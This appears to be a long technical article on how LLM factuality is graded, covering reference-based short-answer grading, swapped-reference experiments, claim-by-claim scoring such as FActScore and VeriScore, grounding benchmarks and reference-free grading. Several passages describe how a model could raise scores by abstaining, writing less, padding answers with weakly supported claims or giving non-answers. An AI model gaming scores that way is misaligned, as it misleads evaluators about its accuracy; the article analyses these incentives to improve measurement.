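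These rules should make verdicts more consistent, though not always more lenient. With the usual 1% margin, for example, 180 stars an hour is outside the range around 200. The rules also narrow what the score measures, since an answer can give the right name, add false details and still count as correct. If *Severance* does give the number of years, a model that says it doesn't has made a false statement, but the new prompt would probably treat that answer as an abstention.

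The new rule on multiple candidates is more lenient. The original prompt used a list of three guesses at the names of Barack Obama's daughters as an example of an incorrect answer. The new prompt uses nearly the same list as an example of "not attempted", a grade that lowers F less. Haas and colleagues support their changes with examples of old and new verdicts. Error rates measured against human labels would be stronger evidence.

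### The swapped-reference experiment

Better instructions only help if the grader follows them. When Lee and colleagues replaced true references with false ones, GPT-4o often graded answers from its own memory instead of against the reference.

The questions came from four public sets. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, SciQ covers science, and FreshQA asks about facts that change at different speeds. The first three sets supplied 1,000 questions each, and FreshQA supplied 452. Each question had a false reference and two full-sentence answers, one stating the true reference and the other the false one. In a random swap, the false reference came from another question with the same type of answer, so the number of University of California campuses might change from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong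 answer. Human annotators checked the results.

Each question then gave four pairings of reference and answer.

| Reference | Answer | Verdict the instructions require |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct |
| True | False | Incorrect |
| False | False, matching the reference | Correct |
| False | True | Incorrect |

Lee and colleagues ran thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on these pairings, using SimpleQA's original prompt. Their main measure is the grader's accuracy with true references minus its accuracy with false ones. This gap is zero for a grader that always follows the reference.

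The next table shows results for five of the graders on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns give the share of answers each grader accepted when the reference was false. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Grader | Accuracy, true references | Accuracy, false references | Accepts the matching false answer | Accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
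| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen-3-30B scored close to 50% because they rejected about 85% of both the answers that matched a false reference and the true answers that contradicted it, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that met either condition. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference.

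How a wrong reference affects a factuality score therefore depends on the grader. GPT-5 will reward a model that repeats the reference's error and penalize one that answers correctly. GPT-4o will often mark both wrong, which lowers every model's score but favors the mistaken model less.

### Evidence that prior belief is the cause

Lee and colleagues think that graders override references because they rely on their parametric knowledge. In their most direct test, they had each grader answer the questions, selected those where its answer differed from the true reference, and used that answer as the false reference. On NQ-Open the gap almost vanished, so graders have little trouble with a false reference that matches their own answer.

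This result is also reassuring about ordinary use. The true references in this test contradicted the grader's own answers, yet it graded about as accurately with them as with references that matched its answers. If accuracy was high in both cases, as Lee and colleagues' reading implies, then graders usually follow a true reference on questions they would have got wrong. Their memory may be weaker on those questions, which would make the reference easier to follow.

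The size of the gap also fits this explanation. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly. For most graders, it was much larger on SciQ, which covers stable, widely taught facts, than on PopQA.

The graders' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict under the standard prompt but the wrong one when told to reason step by step. In all 50, it explicitly overrode the reference with its own knowledge. When the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* and the false reference was "Bing Russell", it wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan. These cases show how the failure happens, but they can't be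 used to estimate how often it happens because Lee and colleagues chose only cases that had gone wrong.

When the swaps were random, step-by-step prompting made GPT-4o worse on three of the four question sets. On SciQ, its gap grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. If its accuracy with true references stayed near 98%, its accuracy with false ones would have been about 32%, well below chance. But on PopQA the gap shrank from 27.1 to 15.7 points, and with plausible swaps it shrank on all four sets. Reasoning seems to make GPT-4o more likely to accept a plausible reference and more likely to reject an absurd one.

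A direct instruction worked more consistently. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and to use only the reference. This reduced the gap on every question set and for both kinds of swap, but a gap of 34.1 points remained on SciQ with random swaps. Another research group's grading prompt did worse than SimpleQA's, with a gap of 74.3 points on the same test. Rewording the prompt can thus reduce the problem, but can't eliminate it for GPT-4o.

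### Does the problem shrink in better models?

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, and their results for ordinary models support this. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. For Llama 3.1, it fell only from 30.8 points at 8 billion parameters to 27.6 at 70 billion.

But GPT-5's gap on the same test was 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 7.2, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. The two Qwen models are the same size, so the difference probably comes from training one of them to reason. Size may also matter among reasoning models, since the gap on SciQ was 40.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 13.8 for the 30-billion-parameter one. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but their results are hard to explain if the weakness is a fundamental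 limit of model graders. It looks more like a weakness of certain kinds of model, and telling GPT-4o to reason evidently doesn't work as well as training a model to reason.

All thirteen graders date from 2025 or earlier. The closest tests of newer graders mostly concern AI agents that operate software tools. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four graders that check the values an agent enters, such as the ID of a rental car. When they hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, all four graders, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B, tended to score the wrong value higher. In another test, they added text containing the wrong value. Three graders then accepted 28 to 49 of 59 wrong values, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted 2.

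Graders haven't memorized the ID of a particular rental car, so they have no stored answer that could conflict with the text they are given. Ma and colleagues' results therefore fit Lee and colleagues' explanation, even though the graders in the two studies erred in opposite directions. Graders can also rely too much on a correct reference. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' verdicts on agents' plans with the output of a rule-based scorer. Showing the graders the correct plan lowered agreement with the scorer by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect that these graders followed the reference too closely instead of judging the plans independently.

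The best recent evidence on factual questions comes from Feng and colleagues, who found 26 true answers that an older dataset had labeled incorrect because they didn't match its references. Graders that saw only the references mostly followed them, giving these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Newer graders may thus be more likely to follow a bad reference than to overrule a good one, though none of these studies repeats the original experiment on them. An evaluator can do so with a small test: a hundred questions with plausible false references give 400 verdicts across the four pairings. The evaluator should count the two kinds of error separately, because a grader that rejects nearly everything can still have an overall accuracy near 50%.

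### When the grader is right and the reference is wrong

The swapped-reference experiment counts it as an error when a grader does not mark a false answer correct, but someone measuring factuality might want the grader to do that. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes an example of a grader ignoring the reference in ordinary use. It was the only error found in a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who played the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model said that the boy and girl have no names. The researchers regarded this as a correct answer to a more obvious reading of the question, although the girl in Dr. Seuss's book is called Sally.

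Lee and colleagues reply that a grader's job is to follow its instruction to compare the answer with the reference provided, regardless of which answer it would otherwise mark correct. This describes the task fairly, but it doesn't show that graders that follow this instruction produce more accurate factuality scores. That depends on how often the grader is right when it disagrees with the reference.

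On hard questions, the reference is usually more reliable than the grader's memory. GPT-4.1, the grader for SimpleQA Verified, answered only 39.8% of the set's questions correctly when Haas and colleagues tested it. If 3% of the references were wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for the original SimpleQA, the reference would still be right on at least 95% of the questions where GPT-4.1 does not give the reference answer, which are about 60% of the set. This figure probably overstates the case against overriding the reference, because a grader might override only when it is confident, and confident memories are more often right. Still, a grader's memory would have to be very good to improve on references that are 97% accurate.

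Overriding a false reference also does little for models that answer correctly. When SciQ questions were given plausible false references, which are more like real mistakes than the random ones, GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the false answers that matched the reference but only 6% of the true answers. An evaluator therefore can't count on such a grader to correct for errors in the reference set.

The grader should score each answer only against the reference and flag any suspected error in the reference, with a reason, in a separate field that doesn't affect the score. The evaluator logs each flag along with the question, the answer and the versions of the grader and prompt. A person then checks the reference against sources. If the reference is wrong, the evaluator corrects it and regrades every model's answer to that question, because regrading only the answer that exposed the error would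 favor the model that gave it.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, shows how such records help. Its graders must explain their verdicts and base them on verifiable facts. The paper reports that, during development, many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers.

Rejected answers are the most worth reviewing. Feng and colleagues had people check a sample from EVOUNA, a collection of answers that earlier annotators had labeled by comparing them with references. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were factually right, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. The 30% figure would probably be lower for a carefully cleaned set, since many of the labeling errors came from incomplete lists of acceptable answers.

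Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, around this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches the reference unless the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked. Otherwise it consults evidence from Wikipedia, which it retrieves using only the question so that a wrong answer can't influence the search. An ordinary grader that returned only "correct" or "incorrect" wrongly rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones. FactForm's average error rates were about 8% and 7%, so it rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted more incorrect ones.

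A log of conflicts won't include a falsehood that the reference, the grader and the tested model all share, because it causes no conflict. To find such falsehoods, someone also has to check a random sample of accepted answers.

### Changing the grader

Graders also disagree when no one has tampered with the references. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) graded answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions from a Llama model and five retrained versions of it. They used GPT-4o with SimpleQA's prompt, then graded the same answers again with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. Changing the grader changed up to a third of the labels.

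The scores changed much less. The original Llama model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, and none of the six models changed by more than about 6 points. Some label changes must have canceled out, and others were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect overall accuracy. The second grader also left up to 58 of the 817 answers ungraded, and Amatya and colleagues excluded these from its results.

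Five points is still larger than many differences evaluators care about. GPT-4o scored the retrained models FactAlign and FLAME at 43.5% and 42.4%, while gpt-oss-120b scored them at 46.9% and 47.1%, reversing their order. Both graders scored two other retrained models far below the original, so large differences remained after the change of grader. Without human labels for these answers, the comparison can't show which grader is closer to the truth.

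On SimpleQA, accuracy barely changed with the grader, but the original Llama model declined 81% of the questions and got only about 3% right, which left few answers for graders to disagree on. The result is therefore weak evidence that questions with a single short answer avoid the problem. A stronger model that attempts every question would be a better test.

Weaker graders can shift scores further. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from puzzles written by people, compared two small open models with Claude Opus 4.8 as graders of the same answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave scores 14 points higher than Claude's, and Qwen3-14B gave scores 8 points lower. Each grader's shift was about the same for every model family tested. Rewriting the references for a subset of the puzzles changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points and left the ranking unchanged.

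Evaluators therefore need to report the grader's name, version and prompt with each score. Scores from different graders aren't comparable until someone regrades both sets of answers with the same grader. Some evaluators use several graders to avoid depending on one. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A vote removes mistakes that only one of the three makes, but the graders may make the same mistakes, and they all see the same reference. With the missing synonym, three graders that followed the list would all have rejected a correct answer.

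## Scoring long answers claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed splitting a long reply into claims, checking each claim separately and reporting the share that a trusted source supports. When asked for someone's biography in 2023, ChatGPT wrote about 155 words on average, containing about 35 facts, which is more than any single reference answer covers. One verdict on the whole reply would not be very informative, because most replies were partly right. About 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Most later methods for long answers also check them claim by claim.

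### The steps

A grader first splits the answer into claims. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and drops any that can't be checked. Then it retrieves evidence for each remaining claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a model writes, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. He is an inspiring leader, and he was born in Taiwan." The grader replaces "he" with the name, since a search for "he was born in Taiwan" would find nothing useful. It drops the claim that he is an inspiring leader because that is an opinion. It then searches for the founding and the birthplace. If the results support both, the answer scores two out of two.

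The score depends on how finely the grader splits the text. Suppose the model had written 1995 instead of 1993. The first sentence would fail if it counted as one claim, but two of three claims would pass if the grader split it into who founded the company, when and where. Splitting too finely also counts the same information several times. In one case a grader turned a single description into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

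Some sentences are hard to split into separate claims. For example, checking that Chuck Norris won a 1968 championship and that he had a reputation as a martial artist doesn't establish that the victory "solidified" his reputation.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

For FActScore, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

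Min and colleagues define the score by whether a chosen source supports each fact, not by whether the fact is true. They also assume that support is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The first two assumptions roughly hold for Wikipedia biographies. The third is a bigger simplification, since a wrong film credit lowers the score as much as a wrong birthplace.

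The score excludes abstentions and doesn't measure how much a reply covers, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining to answer more often. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version and reported an error below 2%. That error is the difference between the automatic and human scores, not the share of wrong verdicts, and it stays below 2% only if one picks the best variant for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. As a grader, ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but it mostly erred by accepting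 unsupported ones, so its total scores were too high. The other grader's mistakes went in both directions and partly canceled out.

FActScore could leave pronouns such as "he" and "she" unresolved because it checked each biography against one known article. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, checks claims using Google Search, so each claim must make sense on its own. It adds steps to rewrite vague references and remove claims irrelevant to the question. It also introduces F1 at K, a score that rewards coverage and is explained below.

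Later that year, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticized both additions to the pipeline as slow and the relevance check as unreliable. In its test of SAFE on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant. SAFE also extracted statements that don't need checking or can't be checked, such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV."

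VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The grader reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve references. It then uses each claim as a search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | Every fact | Every fact, then a relevance check | Verifiable claims only |
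| Vague references | Left as they are | A separate rewriting step | Resolved during extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | Precision | F1 at K | F1 at K |

Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison favored VeriScore somewhat, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save money and told the annotators to prefer lists with little unverifiable content. More convincingly, the number of claims VeriScore extracted varied sensibly with the type of text, with about two per sentence for biographies and 0.03 for made-up stories.

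### What evaluators use in 2026

VeriScore is still in use, now with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to write only what they are sure of, runs it with GPT-5. Amatya and colleagues used it on long answers from their Llama model and its five retrained versions, none of which clearly beat the original. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares its own method with SAFE, VeriScore and newer variants. One of these variants, FaStFact, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and uses longer documents instead of search snippets.

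Other recent systems let a grading agent decide when to search. The agent in *EAVer* (2026) rates its confidence in each claim and groups the claims by the person or thing they concern. It searches for a group only if its confidence in at least one of the group's claims is medium or low. This avoids many searches, but the agent judges the other groups using only its parametric knowledge, which may contain the same errors as the tested model's.

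Evaluations also differ in what they count as a claim. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, keeps a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and matches the original answer. The extraction prompt in *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, calls for the full sentence containing each claim. A long sentence with one wrong date could therefore fail as a whole in *Nomad*, while *NewsBench* would fail only the claim about the date.

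*NewsBench* also tested its grader, an agent built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on the grading task itself. The team tuned the grader on about 200 expert-labeled claims and tested it on about 300 others that it had held back. An evaluator who puts a new model into a published method can't rely on the original validation and needs to run a similar test.

### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Let *T* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. *K* is the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough for a full answer. Then:

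precision = *S* / *T*

recall at K = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 at K is a harmonic mean, like the F score for short answers, and it is zero if no claim is supported. VeriScore calculates it for each answer and then averages the scores across answers.

Suppose an answer has 25 claims, the evidence supports 15 of them, and *K* is 20. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Now suppose five of the supported claims are true but irrelevant to the question. Without them, 10 of the remaining 20 claims are supported, and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Including those five claims raised precision by 10 points and F1 by 17.

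When *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). As with F, adding a claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.67, a model raises its expected score by adding any claim with more than a one in three chance of being supported, even though such a claim may well be false. Once *S* reaches *K*, recall can't rise further, and a new claim helps on average only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of claims supported so far.

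The score therefore favors long answers, at least up to *K*. Song and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5. The version that averaged 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0, and the one that averaged 8.6 scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to the shorter answers' lower recall. Longer answers give more information, but Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography are less accurate than earlier ones.

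Evaluators choose *K* in different ways. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims, supported or not, extracted from all the tested models' answers in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower. If a typical answer has 25 claims and 15 are supported, its F1 is 0.60 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second.

Either way, a model's score depends on which other models the evaluator tests. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of *K* from different groups of models. The original Llama model scored 0.442 with *K* at 5, a value from a group that included several models whose training had led them to give one-line answers. It scored 0.331 with *K* at 29, the median for a single model scored alone. Evaluators who want comparable scores have to fix *K* in advance and publish it.

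### How much the other choices matter

Amatya and colleagues also changed the evidence, the treatment of empty answers and the rule on relevance. They found that such choices affected the scores more than any of the five retraining methods did.

The source of evidence had the largest effect on biographies. The team checked the claims first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. For the original Llama model, it fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Two retrained models that had scored slightly below the original with web search scored above it with Wikipedia.

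Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. A claim could lack support from Wikipedia without being contradicted by it, because an article leaves out much of a person's life, and the grader was given only short passages from it and could miss support elsewhere in the article. The ten web search results may include unreliable pages or pages about someone else with the same name.

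Claim extraction added noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half yielded identical claim lists. Some differences were probably trivial, such as a change in wording, but *T* can change between runs even if the answer and the evidence stay the same. Measuring small differences between models therefore requires repeated scoring runs as well as many questions.

Precision is undefined (0/0) for an answer with no claims, so scoring such answers requires a rule. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. One retrained model, FAITH, often replied to general questions with a single word, and its precision was 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when they excluded answers with no claims. The two figures imply that only about 13% of its answers contained a claim, so the higher one describes a small and unusual part of its output. Neither figure is informative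 without the number of answers that had no claims.

Answers also got credit for true claims that didn't address the question. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one retrained model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. More than 90% of the claims in its answer counted as supported. The grader also credited repeated claims, counting "was a community leader" twice for the same person, and accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

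Amatya and colleagues had a model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, then stopped crediting the irrelevant ones. Among models that wrote at length, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. The true drops are probably smaller. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

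In the worked example above, this could mean that two of the five deleted claims should have stayed. With those two kept, F1 would be 0.57, compared with 0.67 before filtering and 0.50 after deleting all five.

### How a true claim comes to count as false

A grader can mark a true claim "unsupported" because the snippets from its search cover the topic but not the particular detail. The claim still counts toward *T* but not toward *S*, so it lowers precision as much as a false claim would.

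VeriScore originally separated contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with their search results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Precision on this sample was 55%, but the other 45% of claims were not necessarily false, since the search results contradicted fewer than 3% of all the claims.

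Song and colleagues then looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check. A notice at the bottom of a page, which the snippet hadn't included, confirmed one about Google's software framework Angular. Searching on the remaining 12 turned up only a weak contradiction of one. Many may be true, but they may also be invented details that nobody has bothered to deny, and more searching of the same kind won't show which are which.

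Human checkers have the same difficulty. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were marked unsupported mostly because the article didn't mention something it probably would have if it were true. One of these said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which an article could easily leave out. Annotators had mislabeled three more, including a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page confirmed but Arbore's own page didn't mention.

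Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore misjudged whether search results supported a claim. Two of them independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and both judged that 24 weren't claims at all. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The search results supported the other rejected claims.

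These errors could change a score considerably. The original Llama model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. If the audit's rates applied to all of them, the evidence would support about 17, or 62% of the claims instead of 43%. This estimate is rough because the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably harder to judge. The sample also had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and covered six models, so its rates may not fit any one of them.

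The annotators could use only the evidence shown, and Amatya and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported when that evidence was inconclusive. If the search had missed the evidence for a true claim, rejecting that claim therefore counted as correct. The audit shows that VeriScore underestimates how many claims are supported, and it probably underestimates how many are true by even more.

Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the counts for "contradicted" and "not found" separately. For the 320 claims above, the results would be 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% unresolved. A person could then check a sample of the unresolved claims against better sources than search snippets.

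### Grounding in a supplied document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that supplies the evidence, so checking a claim doesn't require a search. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one). Models are instructed to use only the document, so a response that makes a claim not found there breaks the instructions, even if the claim is true.

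Scoring is all-or-nothing, so one unsupported claim among 30 fails a response that would have a precision of 97% under a claim-by-claim score.

A model could pass by writing almost nothing. If asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document would support. Jacovi and colleagues therefore added an eligibility step, in which graders decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. Responses that don't are ineligible and count as inaccurate.

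The original version disqualified a response only if all three of its graders judged it ineligible. Disqualifications lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The graders probably let many poor responses through. In a test on 450 responses, they mislabeled 63% to 81% of one class and 5% to 16% of the other. The paper doesn't name the classes, but the small effect on scores suggests that the graders missed most of the ineligible responses.

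For grounding, each of the three graders passed or failed each response, and the final score was the average of their pass rates. Jacovi and colleagues used several graders because models tend to rate their own output higher, here by about 3 points on average. To choose the grading prompts, they compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on about 400 responses, most of which were grounded.

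GPT-4o's verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt modeled on SimpleQA's, it accepted 98% of the responses that people had found ungrounded. With a prompt that made it check its work twice, it accepted only 18% of them but rejected 39% of the grounded ones. Its verdicts still matched people's more often with the first prompt, on 84% of responses against 64%, because most responses were grounded. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by a measure that weights performance on grounded and ungrounded responses equally.

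In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the three graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested both on the 320 human-rated responses described earlier. The table shows the error rates of all five graders, each with its chosen prompt.

| Grader | Version | Accepts ungrounded responses | Rejects grounded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 45% | 11% |
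| GPT-4o | Original | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Updated | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Updated | 32% | 27% |

All five graders in the table missed roughly a third to a half of the ungrounded responses. The table doesn't show whether the newer graders are better, because the two versions used different test responses. The graders also differed in strictness. At these rates, if half of a model's responses were grounded, Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass about 76% of all its responses and GPT-4o about 58%. Real scores show a similar gap. When the graders scored OpenAI's o1-preview on the public questions, before the eligibility step, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of its responses and GPT-4o passed 50%. Averaging the graders' scores gives a figure between the two, but that figure may not be accurate.

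Even a perfect grader would measure only whether the response follows from the document. Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. Suppose a company report attributes a fall in revenue to a strike that never happened. A response that gives this explanation passes because it is eligible and fully supported, while a true response that there was no strike fails because it contradicts the document.

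To use a grounding test as a measure of truth, an evaluator would first have to check the documents against other sources.

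## Grading without a reference answer

Evaluators grade without a reference answer or a document because verified answers are slow to produce and most user questions don't come with them. The grader then has only its parametric knowledge, so the score measures how often one model agrees with another. The score can still be close to true accuracy, but evaluators can rely on that only if the grader knows most of the answers and the two models rarely make the same mistakes.

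### The matching-answers model

In the simplest model of this set-up, the grader answers each question itself and accepts the tested model's answer if the two match. If every question has exactly one right answer, two right answers always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one. Two wrong answers match some of the time, and the coincidence rate is how often they do. Then:

judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong) × coincidence rate

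Suppose the grader can correctly answer 800 of 1,000 questions, and the coincidence rate is 0.6. The table shows the results when this grader scores a weaker model and a stronger one.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (accepted) | 550 | 760 |
| Only the tested model right (rejected) | 50 | 140 |
| Only the grader right (rejected) | 250 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer (accepted) | 90 | 36 |
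| Both wrong, different answers (rejected) | 60 | 24 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 79.6% |

The weaker model gets credit for 90 wrong answers and loses it for 50 right ones, so its score is 4 points too high. The stronger model gets credit for 36 wrong answers and loses it for 140 right ones, so its score is more than 10 points too low. The measured gap between them is less than 16 points, while the true gap is 30.

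A model that answered every question correctly would match the grader only on the 800 questions the grader answers correctly, so it would score 80%. An exact copy of the grader would score 100%, despite answering only 80% of the questions correctly. An evaluator who relied on this grader would therefore rank the copy above the perfect model.

The coincidence rate matters mostly for weak models. Lowering the rate from 0.6 to one third reduces the weaker model's score to 60%, which happens to match its true accuracy. The stronger model's score falls only to 78%, because the error in that score comes mainly from the 140 questions that the model gets right and the grader gets wrong.

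The same grader's error rates also vary with the model it grades. Its sensitivity is 92% and its specificity 78% for the weaker model, compared with 84% and 64% for the stronger one. This complicates any statistical correction that applies error rates measured on one model's answers to another's.

### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. They used data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models matched about 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13%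 for random picks.

Models from the same developer shared more errors, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Accuracy mattered more than a common developer on HELM, but less on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Some pairs gave almost identical wrong answers for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

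These figures probably overstate how many false beliefs the models share. People who write multiple-choice questions choose tempting wrong options, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the true answer would count as making the same mistake. This matters most for strong models. Free-text questions allow many more wrong answers than the three or nine in a multiple-choice question, which should lower the coincidence rate. The rate of 0.6 in the worked example may therefore be too high for a test like SimpleQA.

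Kim and colleagues then applied the matching-answers model to real data, using the answers of the most accurate HELM model from each developer as the key for grading other models. Each grader scored less accurate models too high, especially those from its own developer, and scored more accurate models too low. They conclude that evaluators need verified answers to check each pairing of grader and tested model. But these graders didn't read the answers they were grading, so the experiment can't show whether a grader that did read them would accept a correct answer different from its own.

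### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested graders that did see the answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test, and collected six models' responses to all 200. Three annotators judged each of the 1,200 responses, using the reference and any outside source except chatbots. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict and compared the remaining labels with five graders' verdicts.

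The table splits the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly when it took the test itself. The figures are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of verdicts are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Grader | No reference, question it got right | No reference, question it got wrong | Human reference, question it got right | Human reference, question it got wrong |
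|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the graders' verdicts on questions they had answered wrong themselves were nearly worthless. This affects a large part of the test, since even GPT-4o, the best model tested, got about a third of the finance questions wrong. A human-written reference removed most of the problem for all five graders.

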